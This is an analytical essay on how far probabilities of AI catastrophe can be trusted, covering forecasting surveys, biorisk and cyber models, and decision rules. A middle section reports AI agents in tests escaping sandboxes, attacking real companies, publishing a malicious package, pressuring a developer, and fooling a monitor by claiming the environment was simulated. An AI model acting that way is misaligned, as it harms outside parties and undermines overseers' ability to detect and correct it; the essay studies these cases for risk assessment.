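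His case for researching which kind of world we live in is stronger. If a study could show whether the danger was 0.1% or 19.9%, we would buy the precaution only in the second case, and our average cost would fall from $5 million to $2.55 million. The study would be worth up to $2.45 million, which we couldn't work out from the 10% average alone.

The random mixing also treats the steps as independent, but people who are pessimistic about one step are often pessimistic about others. When Bates kept each person's six answers together, the mean product was about 17%. The simulated worlds are made from survey answers, so they show how much 42 people disagree, not how often worlds like ours turn out to be safe.

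### Epidemics: some measured parts

Some models tie at least a few of their steps to data. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top forecasters about a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. These were the median expert's answers:

| Assumption | Annual risk |
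|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders and customers | 0.4% |

All four numbers are opinions, but anyone can check whether AI has passed the test. Most participants expected AI to pass after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model had already passed by April 2025. This result undermines the first row. An expert who says 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI passes can give AI at most a 20% chance of passing, because a higher chance would put the overall probability above 0.3%.

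By the experts' reasoning, the risk should then have been about 1.5%. But Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that in a later survey of 77 superforecasters and experts, the median for a similar outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%. The participants and the definition were somewhat different, so the forecasters may not have contradicted themselves. Still, the later median doesn't seem to include the fivefold increase that the capability was supposed to cause, even though the capability had arrived.

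That survey accompanied a randomised trial by the nonprofit Active Site. The trial measured a later step on the path to harm, giving 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks like those involved in reconstructing a virus. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use language models.

| Completed all three core tasks | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 12% | 6.6% |
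| Internet and language models | 27% | 5.2% |

Forecasts were too low for the written test and too high for the laboratory trial. Virologists' forecasts for the trial were the least accurate, with medians of 30% and 40%. A high score on virology questions evidently wasn't a good measure of how much a model would help a beginner in the laboratory. However, the trial had only about five successes in one group and four in the other, too few to rule out that language models doubled the success rate, and it only tested models from mid-2025.

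After seeing the results, the forecasters lowered their median for an outbreak from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found 25% success with language models and 5% without. The trial measures how much AI helps novices. To get from there to the probability of an epidemic, the forecasters had to use their own judgment about how many people would try and whether anyone would stop them. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* contains a model that converts test results into expected deaths from attacks by lone individuals. For this step, it also uses the judgment of its author, six experts and five superforecasters.

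### Reactors and cyberattacks

Since the 1970s, nuclear engineers have estimated the risk of a meltdown with a method called probabilistic risk assessment. They start with an event such as a broken pipe, list the safeguards that would all have to fail before the core melts, and multiply the event's frequency by the safeguards' failure rates. Many of these rates come from records of real pumps and valves. If a backup pump fails one time in 100, two independent pumps fail together one time in 10,000. But if a tenth of pump failures have a cause that disables both, such as a flood, both fail about one time in 900. Engineers therefore estimate failures with a shared cause separately.

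This method's estimates can also be compared with outcomes, and the results are mixed. A large American study in 1975 estimated about one core meltdown in 20,000 years of reactor operation. Five large power reactors have suffered major meltdowns in roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, three of them after a single tsunami at Fukushima. The 1975 study covered only American designs, so the comparison is rough. An error of about fivefold would be serious for a regulator, but it is far smaller than the disagreement among Carlsmith's reviewers.

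*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) applies the approach to general-purpose AI. An assessor works through a system's capabilities, knowledge and access to the world, traces how each could lead to harm in society, and records a range for the likelihood and severity along with the evidence. This should help the assessor overlook fewer paths to harm, and it lets critics see which assumptions to challenge. But it can't supply the failure rates. Tests can measure some of what an AI system can do, but nobody has thousands of hours of records on how often the safeguards around a highly capable system fail, so most of the likelihoods are still the assessor's opinion.

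More data exist on cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), by the nonprofit SaferAI, presents nine risk models of particular kinds of attack. Each estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage each successful attack does. The estimates combine AI systems' measured scores on two cybersecurity tests with experts' judgments of how much a given score would change each factor. The project also uses language models to simulate experts, but these may share the same errors, as the 241 language models in Kauk's survey probably did.

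If AI raised all four factors by half, the expected damage would rise about fivefold. But if the estimate of each factor could be too high or too low by a factor of two, the result could be off by a factor of about four if the errors are independent and 16 if they all go in the same direction. titotal points out that multiplying many uncertain numbers tends to give a lognormal distribution, with plausible answers spread over several powers of ten. The cyber models are promising because insurers and security firms record attacks every year. If a model wrongly predicts twice as many successful attacks, its makers can soon discover the error and find out which factor caused it. The records are less useful for the largest attacks, whose cost depends on the fat tail.

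### When the model itself may be wrong

In 1954 American physicists tested a hydrogen bomb that they expected to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15. They had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would add almost nothing to the explosion, and more care with the rest of the calculation would not have corrected this mistake. *Probing the Improbable* (Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, 2010) argues that such mistakes matter most when the calculated risk is very small.

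Suppose an AI company calculates that its new model has a one in 10 million chance of causing a disaster next year. Reviewers think there is a one in 1,000 chance that the analysis contains a serious flaw, in which case they would put the risk at one in 100. The total is then

0.999 × 0.0000001 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0000101,

or about one in 99,000. This is a hundred times the calculated risk, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the company refined its analysis until the calculated risk was one in a billion, the total would barely change. The possibility of a flaw sets a floor, and the company can lower it only by making a flaw less likely or less dangerous. A second analysis by another team helps, but not much if both teams rely on the same assumption.

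Thorstad's 0.00002% is open to this objection. If there is even a 1% chance that his reasoning is mistaken, and the risk would then be 5%, the total is 0.05%, or 2,500 times his figure. He could fairly reply that the 5% is no better supported than his number. The argument shows how certain one has to be of an analysis before repeating a tiny probability from it, but it doesn't provide a better probability. It is also much weaker against an estimate like Carlsmith's 5%, since a flaw there could easily mean the true risk is lower.

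### A number or a map of disagreements

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can deduce a probability of extinction from AI, because there is no theory to deduce it from, whereas there is one for asteroids. This seems right for Carlsmith's estimate. His 5% follows from his six numbers by the rules of probability, but no theory or record supports those numbers, and he writes that readers should hold them very lightly. The objection is weaker for epidemics and cyberattacks, where experiments and records can correct some parts of an estimate, though not yet the parts that matter most for the largest disasters.

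One useful test is whether the answer survives a different division of the question. In 2023, 21 superforecasters reviewed Carlsmith's report:

| | Carlsmith | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 5% |
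| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the above | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% |

A product of medians can differ from the median of people's products, so the gap between the 0.2% and the 1% doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent. But the same group gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, in that case, a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Together these imply at least a 2.4% chance of such a catastrophe by 2200. The later deadline may explain part of the difference. Even so, whether the estimated risk is above 1% depends on which of these figures is used.

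The superforecasters' total was lower than Carlsmith's because of the last three steps, where their combined probability was about one-fiftieth of his. They expected people to prevent or contain the damage, and many doubted that humanity losing power would be a catastrophe. Their combined probability for the first three steps was twice his, so their scepticism did not come from thinking that dangerous systems would never exist. Evidence on how companies and governments respond when AI systems misbehave is therefore much more relevant to this disagreement than another forecast of when AGI will arrive.

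The sceptics and concerned experts who debated for eight weeks also agreed more than their estimates for 2100 suggested. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. The sceptics put it at 30% and the concerned group at 40%, so much of their dispute was about how soon the harm would come and how severe it would be.

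A product is usable as a number when records or experiments support the steps that affect it most, and when people who divide the question differently get answers close enough to lead to the same decision. Reactor assessments nearly meet this standard, and models of ordinary cyberattacks could meet it within a few years. For an AI takeover, the steps are worth writing down even if nobody multiplies them. Carlsmith wrote that his main hope was to set out the arguments so that people could debate them productively, rather than to push for a specific number.

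## Sorting ten AI risk questions by what a probability can tell

A question can pass one check and fail another. Total losses from cyberattacks have years of insurance records behind them but perhaps no usable average, while extinction has a loss of fixed size, at least for people now alive, but no record at all. The table below applies all the checks to ten questions and gives each one of four verdicts:

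- A: forecast it and score the forecast.
- B: give a distribution of outcomes and correct it for known bias.
- C: give only conditional estimates or bounds.
- D: keep the number out of the decision.

| Question | Resolvable | Tail | Payoff | Reference class | Scored record | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will an agent from a leading laboratory enter an outside system without permission within a year? | Yes, if someone discloses it | Probably fat | Simple | Cases from 2026 | None yet | A |
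| How many incidents will AI companies report under US state laws next year? | Yes, if the states publish a count | Unknown | Limited | Almost none | None yet | A |
| What will the best score on a given benchmark be in a year? | Yes | Thin | Limited | Past scores | Several years; broad panels guess too low | B |
| In which year will AI outdo professionals in all non-physical work? | Only by a panel's vote | Long; it may never happen | Open-ended | Weak | Revisions but no outcomes | B, with a wide range |
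| How much will AI-enabled cyberattacks cost next year? | Only with an agreed definition | Fat | Open-ended | Cyber losses in general | None | C |
| Will an AI-assisted epidemic kill over 100,000 people by 2030? | The deaths yes, AI's part perhaps not | Fat | Open-ended | Very weak | Poor on the steps, none on the outcome | C |
| Does a given model hide harmful aims? | Only if someone exposes them | Unknown | Open-ended | Earlier models | None | C |
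| Will AI cause human extinction by 2100? | Only as a "no" | None | Simple if only the living count | None agreed | None | C or D |
| How many deaths should we expect from AI this century? | No | Fat | Open-ended | None | None | D |
| By how much would one law change the risk of extinction? | No | None | Simple if only the living count | None | None | D |

A question can get an A before forecasters are good at it. Nobody has a track record of forecasting incidents reported under state law, and next year's forecasts will be mostly guesswork. But the answer comes within months and the question can be repeated every year, so a track record will build up. A new law or a broader definition of "incident" could double the count without any change in how AI behaves, so the question should specify the law and the official publication that will settle it.

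The two B questions differ in how well anyone can correct the answers. Broad panels have underestimated benchmark scores in several years, which gives a rough idea of how much to add. Forecasters have also repeatedly moved their forecasts of when AI will outdo professionals to earlier dates, but none of those dates has arrived, so the size of the remaining error is unknown and the sensible correction is a wider range.

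The first problem with the cyberattack question is that "AI-enabled" could cover an attacker who only used a chatbot to correct spelling. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents case studies of operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including some cyberattacks and frauds. These cases show that attackers use AI, but they can't be added up to estimate total losses, because Anthropic sees only its own customers and the cases are attempts it stopped. Total cyber losses are an upper bound on AI-enabled losses, but their distribution also has a fat tail.

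The answer to each D question is a number that no outcome could contradict. There will be one death toll for the century, and it could be far above or below a correct expected value. The expected value also adds little to the extinction estimate it contains. With eight billion people alive, the XPT's medians of 0.38% and 3% contribute 30 million and 240 million expected deaths before counting smaller disasters. If someone estimated that the law lowers the risk from 3% to 2.9%, the difference would be a twenty-sixth of the gap between the two medians, and no one could check it, because we will see only what happens with the law or what happens without it.

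### Agent incidents in 2026

All the published cases of AI agents breaking into outside systems that are counted here appeared after the start of July 2026. By mid-October there were enough to estimate a rate.

Anthropic disclosed four incidents, all in "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must retrieve a secret from a target machine. Claude was told in its prompts that it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the repository programmers use to install most Python software. An internal research model and an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems.

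OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes another OpenAI agent that got around the access controls of a government website and took 24 years of hospital bed data. Meta and Google have confirmed that their models entered companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). If Meta and Google count for one incident each, the total is eight incidents.

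The earliest known case dates from January, so eight incidents in about eleven months is a reasonable starting rate. If incidents arrive at random at that rate, we should expect 8 × 3/11, or about 2.2, in the next three months, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−2.2), or 89%. Other ways of counting are just as defensible:

| What counts as an incident | Number in 2026 | Chance of another within three months | The same, if precautions have cut the rate by three quarters |
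|---|---|---|---|
| Break-ins, with Anthropic's four as one because they share a cause | 5 | 74% | 29% |
| Break-ins | 8 | 89% | 42% |
| Any disclosed case of an agent exceeding its permissions | 26 | 99.9% | 83% |

The last row adds all 19 cases on OpenAI's list, some of which involved no break-in, and one case from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model in the AISI case pressured a real developer to approve harmful code.

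Since the summer, OpenAI has blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes new monitoring of its tests, including a classifier that can block a model's actions as they happen. But agents in ordinary use still need the internet, and the hospital data case began as a research task rather than a hacking exercise. A probability of about 70% for a break-in within three months seems fair. Even if the rate of break-ins fell by three quarters, one would be as likely over a full year as over three months at the old rate, so a one-year forecast of around 90% is reasonable.

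We learn little about who forecasts well from a single yearly question with a probability of 90%. Asking about each of five companies every quarter would give 20 answers a year, with probabilities much further from certainty. The answers would be correlated, since companies share contractors and copy each other's methods, but we would still identify a bad forecaster sooner.

### How disclosure and testing distort the rate

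The dates on which companies publish incidents are a poor guide to when the incidents happened. Most of OpenAI's 19 cases took place in May or June, but the company began publishing reports under a new disclosure framework only in September, as Forlini reported in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026). Plotting the cases by publication date would therefore show a sudden outbreak in the autumn. Plotting them by the date they happened would make the most recent months look quiet even if they were not, because companies can discover incidents months later. The four cases that OpenAI added in October had all happened in June, and it had learned of three of them only in August or September.

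Insurers face this problem when claims arrive years after an accident, and they estimate how many are still to come from how late past claims were. Forecasters can do the same with AI incidents once there are enough of them. For now, the simplest remedy is to give the question two dates, for example by asking whether a break-in will happen by 5 March 2027 and become public by the end of September. If only half of the break-ins became public by the second date, the 89% in the table would fall to 66%.

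The number of known incidents also depends on how hard a company looks. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet, and found three incidents. In August it found a fourth in transcripts that the search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of test and training, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further cases as serious. The first search gives a rate of one incident in 47,000 transcripts, while four incidents in 481 million gives one in 120 million. Neither rate estimates the chance that Claude will break into something when a customer uses it, because the first comes from hacking exercises and most of the transcripts behind the second gave the model little opportunity to do so.

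The numerator also depends on what counts as one incident. Anthropic's four incidents comprised seven runs, because Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four of those runs. 15 outside systems installed the Mythos 5 package, so a strict judge could count that incident as 15 or more.

Future counts will reflect changes in both behaviour and detection. Isolating test environments should prevent break-ins, while better monitoring uncovers a larger share of those that still happen. If Anthropic reports two incidents next year instead of four, its models may have improved, or it may have run fewer dangerous tests. A company could make its counts easier to interpret by publishing how many test runs it performed, how many had internet access and how many it searched.

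### Why severity is harder than count

None of these incidents appears to have caused a disaster, but the next one could be worse. PyPI removed the Mythos 5 package in less than an hour. If it had stayed up for a week, the same behaviour could have reached many more than 15 systems. The damage depended largely on how quickly a third party reacted, which no test of the model could have predicted.

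Companies also rate severity themselves, and their ratings change. OpenAI marked two of the four cases it added in October as "critical". When Anthropic disclosed its first three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it considered them closer to operational failures, believing that Claude had mistaken its targets for part of a simulation. By September, within six weeks of that disclosure, it had concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and it called the same incidents serious.

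If the next incident comes from the same distribution as the previous eight, it has a one in nine chance of being the worst so far, whatever the shape of the distribution. How much worse depends on the tail. With the tail index of 0.74 that Henderson and colleagues found for the number of victims of cyber events, a new record has an 18% chance of being at least ten times the old one. With an index of 2, the chance is 1%. The probability that the next incident is at least ten times worse than any before it is therefore about 2% in the first case and 0.1% in the second. We can't determine which case we are in from eight incidents without published costs.

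So the A applies only to whether break-ins occur and how many there are. For severity, forecasters could give the chance that a single incident affects more than 100 organisations or costs more than $10 million, but an estimate of the expected cost would deserve a C.

### METR's review of a "low" risk

The break-ins left traces in transcripts. A model with harmful aims might behave well until it had a chance to succeed, so a lack of traces is much weaker evidence about its aims than about break-ins. Whether a model has harmful aims matters for any decision to give it more access or less supervision, and companies answer that question, usually in words rather than as a probability.

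Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from "very low" in the previous assessment. (Misalignment means that a model acts on aims its developer didn't intend.) The report breaks the risk into parts much as Carlsmith does, but rates them in words instead of percentages. One of its main claims is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that is unknown and affects its behaviour in general. Anthropic bases this on its experience of earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, a review of the current models' training, and tests of their behaviour. It considers some of these arguments sufficient only for "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

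Several weak reasons can add up to a strong one, unless they can all fail from the same cause, as when one flood disables both of a reactor's pumps. A model that can tell when someone is examining it might defeat several of these checks at once. Anthropic's report lists among its limitations that models may notice evaluations more often than the company believes. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic's report concedes such objections without changing its conclusions. That complaint is hard to settle when the ratings are verbal, because nobody can tell how much a concession should have changed a rating of "very unlikely".

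Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Based partly on examples that weren't public, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

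Anthropic had already found one such weakness while studying the break-ins. Its offline monitor, an AI system that reads transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of the actions Mythos 5 took in the PyPI incident. The model had written in its reasoning that the environment was simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

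METR's agreement with "low" therefore puts an upper bound on the risk. The probability of a catastrophe from hidden aims is the probability that the model has them times the probability that it would succeed in acting on them. If the second is below 1%, the product is below 1% even if the model is certainly malicious. This is a good reason to call the risk low, but it provides no evidence about the model's aims, and the bound weakens as models become more capable. Anyone who takes METR's verdict to mean "the model is probably safe to trust" is relying on the part of the argument that METR found inadequate.

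A period without known incidents doesn't fill this gap. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was "very low", but said it would have been less confident without weeks of public use free of major incidents. An early version of the model had broken into outside systems in January, and Anthropic discovered this only in August. The discovery showed that a serious incident can go unnoticed for about seven months, though it didn't refute METR's argument, which was about the released model running with safeguards.

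### Rates measured on models that suspect a test

Running a model through a dangerous situation hundreds of times seems like an ideal way to measure how often it misbehaves. Anthropic did this after the break-ins, using simulated environments in which an AI auditor played the outside world.

| Simulated situation | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking exercise that has no permitted solution: share of runs with a severely harmful action | 82% | 31% | 33% |
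| Coding task that the model can't finish inside its sandbox: share with an attempted escape | 59% | 15% | 0% |
| Simplified copy of the attack on Hugging Face: share with an attack | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The hacking exercise had 150 runs, so the sampling error on its 82% rate is only about six percentage points. Two other problems matter more. The rate for Mythos 5 ranges from 0% to 82% depending on the situation, and nobody knows how often customers create each kind of situation. The auditor was also trying to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates above what a fixed environment would produce.

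A more fundamental problem is that the models often correctly treated the environment as fake. In every run of the hacking exercise in which Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, it had written that the situation was unreal in some way. It treated everything as simulated in 76% of those runs, and in the other 24% it treated the computers as real but the people it met as bots or actors.

The test can't show that the model is harmless when it believes its surroundings are real. Mythos 5 did nothing severely harmful in 27 of the 150 runs (18%). Even if it believed its surroundings were real in all 27, observing no severe harm in 27 cases doesn't rule out a true rate of 10%. In one of the real break-ins, Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway, assuming that the exercise covered it.

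Suppose a model decides its environment is fake in 60% of test runs and does harm in half of those, so the measured rate of harm is 30%. If it mistook 1% of similar real tasks for simulations, did harm in half of those, and never did harm otherwise, the rate in real use would be 0.5%. If it made the mistake in one task in 10,000, the rate would be 0.005%. The test measures how often the model does harm when it thinks its environment is fake, but estimating how often it mistakes real tasks for simulations requires data from real use.

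This calculation also assumes that Mythos 5 was sincere when it said it was in a simulation. When Anthropic's researchers reran the PyPI incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. It was also more likely to acknowledge possible harm when told that no outsider would see its answer. The simulation claim may therefore have been partly an excuse, in which case the measured rate might predict the rate in real use better than the calculation suggests.

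A model that suspects it is being evaluated can also look safer than it is, because it has a reason to behave well whatever it would do unobserved. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested but disagree about why newer models did better. The improvement should extend to real use if it came from better training, but it might not if the newer models had just become better at noticing evaluations, and the scores alone fit both explanations.

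This question differs from the benchmark forecasts because the direction of the error is uncertain. Benchmark forecasters had been wrong in the same direction for years, so one could shift the next forecast to correct for it. A test of conduct may overstate the danger because the model responds to signs that no real person can get hurt, or understate it because the model responds to signs that someone is watching. Choosing a correction factor requires knowing which effect is larger, and the balance may differ from one model to the next.

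Passing a test is weak evidence that a model lacks harmful aims if a model with such aims would recognise the test. Suppose we give a 10% chance that a model has harmful aims, and a model without them passes the test 99% of the time. If a model with harmful aims would pass only 10% of the time, a pass lowers our probability to about 1%. If it would recognise the test and pass 90% of the time, a pass lowers our probability only to 9.2%. Repeating the test a thousand times hardly helps if the model recognises it every time.

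Researchers can still learn how strongly behaviour depends on realism by changing one clue at a time. Opus 4.7 became much less likely to continue its attack when Anthropic added hints that nobody had authorised it. But such results also vary with the situation. Opus 5 declined to continue practically every time when placed at the decisive moments of the Mythos 5 incident, but almost never did so when placed at those of the internal research model's incident.

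The C for hidden aims follows from the points above. A company can responsibly estimate how often its monitor would catch a model instructed to evade it, or how much damage a model could do with a given level of access. It can use these conditional estimates and bounds to make decisions about access. It has no comparable support for a bare claim such as "there is a 4% chance that this model is hiding something."

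### What would move a question to another verdict

The benchmark question would move from B to A for a group whose recent forecasts show no consistent bias. The 421 participants in the 2025 contest nearly met that condition. The question could also drop below B if a company's models cheat so often that the tester can't settle on a score. The question then can't be resolved, and a good record on earlier versions is of little use.

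The question of when AI will outdo professionals in all non-physical work is close to a C, because its reference class is weak and its answer would be decided by a vote. It would help to divide the question into 20 occupations, such as translators, accountants and radiologists, and have forecasters name a year for each, with a separate test for each occupation. Some of these forecasts could be checked long before the last, and if the first five all turned out three years late, we could correct the rest for that bias.

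Cyber losses could partly move to B if insurers recorded which claims involved an AI agent and agreed on what counts as involvement. After several years, forecasters could give a useful distribution for the number of such claims and for the loss in a typical year. The expected total loss would stay at C, since it depends on events larger than any in the record.

Whether a probability of extinction is useful depends on the decision. Someone comparing two measures that cost the same may need to know only which one lowers the risk more, and can work with conditional estimates. But if a measure is worthwhile at a 3% risk and not at 0.38%, the answer depends on which group of forecasters one believes, and we have no track record that favours either. In that case, the decision should not be based on the probability. For the effect of a law, it is better to replace the question than to improve the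 estimate. We can find out within two years whether a reporting law shortens the time between an incident and its disclosure, although we still won't know the law's effect on extinction.

The question about hidden aims could move up or down in this sorting. To move up, it needs a track record, and one way to start is to treat each audit before a model's release as a forecast. The auditor would list the kinds of misconduct she expects and how severe they could get, and someone else would check six months later what had come to light. Anthropic's audits would have failed this test in 2026, since by its own account they gave no warning of misalignment as severe as in the break-ins. But if companies release a dozen major models a year, a year without surprises would rule out only failure rates above about a quarter.

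Outsiders also need to see enough to do the checking. In June, METR (2026) reported that deeper access had allowed it to state a bound on risk, and it favoured regular assessments of a whole company over reviews of single models. Even when an assessor has access, its readers may not be able to follow the reasoning. Anthropic shared extensive private data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Readers can't repeat the assessment without that evidence.

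The question would drop to D if models became capable of causing a catastrophe before the tests improved, because limited capability was METR's main reason for accepting "low". That may happen soon. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

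## Choosing between actions when the probability is poorly known

A government that distrusts every probability of AI catastrophe still has to decide what to do about AI, even if it decides to do nothing. Whether it needs a better estimate depends on what each option would cost. Suppose it is considering three policies for a new kind of AI system that will turn out to be either benign or harmful. The costs below are invented figures in billions of dollars. They include both the burden of the policy and any damage.

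| Policy | Cost if the AI proves benign | Cost if it proves harmful |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 1,000 |
| Staged controls | 10 | 300 |
| Ban | 200 | 220 |

Under staged controls, developers must pass safety tests before each wider release. This means a loss of 10 whether or not the AI is harmful, plus 290 of damage if it is. The ban gives up 200 in benefits, and 20 of damage remains possible because somebody may build the system anyway.

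### The break-even probability

If p is the probability that the AI is harmful, the expected costs are 1,000p with no rule, 10 + 290p with staged controls and 200 + 20p with a ban. The break-even probabilities are 1.4%, where the first two costs are equal (710p = 10), and 70%, where the last two are equal (270p = 190). Having no rule is cheapest below 1.4%, staged controls are cheapest between 1.4% and 70%, and a ban is cheapest above 70%.

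The government should make the same choice at any probability between 1.4% and 70%, so establishing whether the danger is 5% or 50% would not affect its decision. Precision matters near 1.4%. The XPT's median forecasts for extinction caused by AI, used here only as an illustration, fall on either side of that threshold. At the superforecasters' 0.38%, the expected loss is 3.8 with no rule and 11.1 with staged controls. At the experts' 3%, it is 30 with no rule and 18.7 with staged controls.

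A government that relies on 0.38% when the true probability is 3% adds 11.3 to its expected loss, while the opposite mistake adds 7.3. Staged controls are therefore the better choice if both estimates seem equally likely to be right. The average probability is then 1.69%, and the expected loss is 14.9 with staged controls and 16.9 with no rule.

### What better information is worth

Suppose the government could find out which of the two estimates was right before choosing. Half the time it would learn that the correct estimate was 0.38%, have no rule and pay 3.8. The other half it would impose controls and pay 18.7. The average is 11.25, about 3.7 less than the 14.9 it expects to pay without the information, so it should pay at most 3.7 to find out.

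The study's value drops to about 0.9 if it picks the right estimate only 70% of the time, and to zero if it does so 60% of the time. At 60% reliability, the average probability is still 1.43% even after a result of "0.38%". That is just above the break-even point, so the government would impose controls whatever the study found.

No upcoming study seems likely to do even that well. In the eight-week debate between sceptics and concerned experts, the participants expected that answering even one of their best questions would barely change the gap between them. The government could probably spend its money better on lowering the cost of the controls or testing the system. Cutting the fixed cost of the controls from 10 to 5 would save the government 5, more than it could gain from knowing the right estimate. A test that revealed whether this system was harmful would be worth 11.2, because the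 government could then ban the system only if it was harmful.

### Four rules applied to the same costs

People have proposed several rules for choosing when they don't trust the probability. Here is what each gives for the three policies:

| What the rule compares | No rule | Staged controls | Ban | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost at 0.38% | 3.8 | 11.1 | 200.1 | No rule |
| Expected cost at 3% | 30 | 18.7 | 200.6 | Staged controls |
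| Highest possible cost (maximin) | 1,000 | 300 | 220 | Ban |
| Greatest regret (minimax regret) | 780 | 80 | 200 | Staged controls |
| Highest expected cost between 0.38% and 3% | 30 | 18.7 | 200.6 | Staged controls |

The standard advice is to minimise expected cost, which keeps the total cost lowest over many decisions if the probabilities are about right. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, argues that officials can't really avoid doing this because, unlike someone offered a bet, they can't decline to choose, and each policy amounts to a bet that its benefits will exceed its costs. The best objection is that the result depends on a number nobody can support. Someone who averages the two XPT medians must first decide how much weight to give each, and the forecasters' records offer no basis for that decision. Staged controls minimise expected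 cost only if the experts' 3% gets more than about 39% of the weight.

Maximin avoids the problem by leaving probabilities out. You choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, which here is the ban. A Lawfare article on AI regulation describes a widely held view that such precaution may be justified when a new technology creates a "nontrivial" risk of catastrophe that nobody can quantify. But a risk is nontrivial only if its probability exceeds some minimum. Without that condition, a government following maximin would ban the AI even if the chance of harm were one in a billion. A regulator following maximin would also have to reject Phillips-Robins's hypothetical heart drug, which will probably save thousands of lives but carries a 0.001% chance that the trials missed a serious long-term danger.

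*Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, which mentions AI as a possible application, describes maximin as tempting when probabilities are unavailable. But it argues that the rule has serious problems if avoiding the worst case imposes high costs, gives up large benefits or "miracles", or creates uncertain risks of its own. A ban on AI could do all three. Suppose benign AI would also bring medical advances worth 5,000 under either of the other policies. Maximin would still lead to the ban, because those benefits don't change the worst outcomes.

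Minimax regret takes lost benefits into account. Regret is the difference between a policy's cost and the cost of the best policy in the same circumstances. If the AI proves benign, the best policy costs nothing, so the regret is 10 for staged controls and 200 for the ban. If it proves harmful, the ban is best at 220, so the regret is 80 for staged controls and 780 for no rule. Minimax regret selects staged controls because their maximum regret is the smallest. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), which covers the economic models behind climate policy, says maximin is often too conservative. It cites a 2012 study by Iverson that used minimax regret instead, with climate sensitivity and the damage from warming among the unknowns.

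A weakness of choosing by regret is that adding an option nobody would choose can change the decision. Suppose the options also include a worldwide shutdown of large data centres, which costs 500 if the AI is benign and 50 if it is harmful. The lowest possible cost in the harmful case is now 50, so the greatest regret for staged controls rises to 250. The ban's stays at 200, and the shutdown's is 500. The ban now has the smallest greatest regret and is chosen, although the costs of the ban and of staged controls have not changed. Anyone who wants a particular result could try to get it by adding options.

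### Holding a range instead of a number

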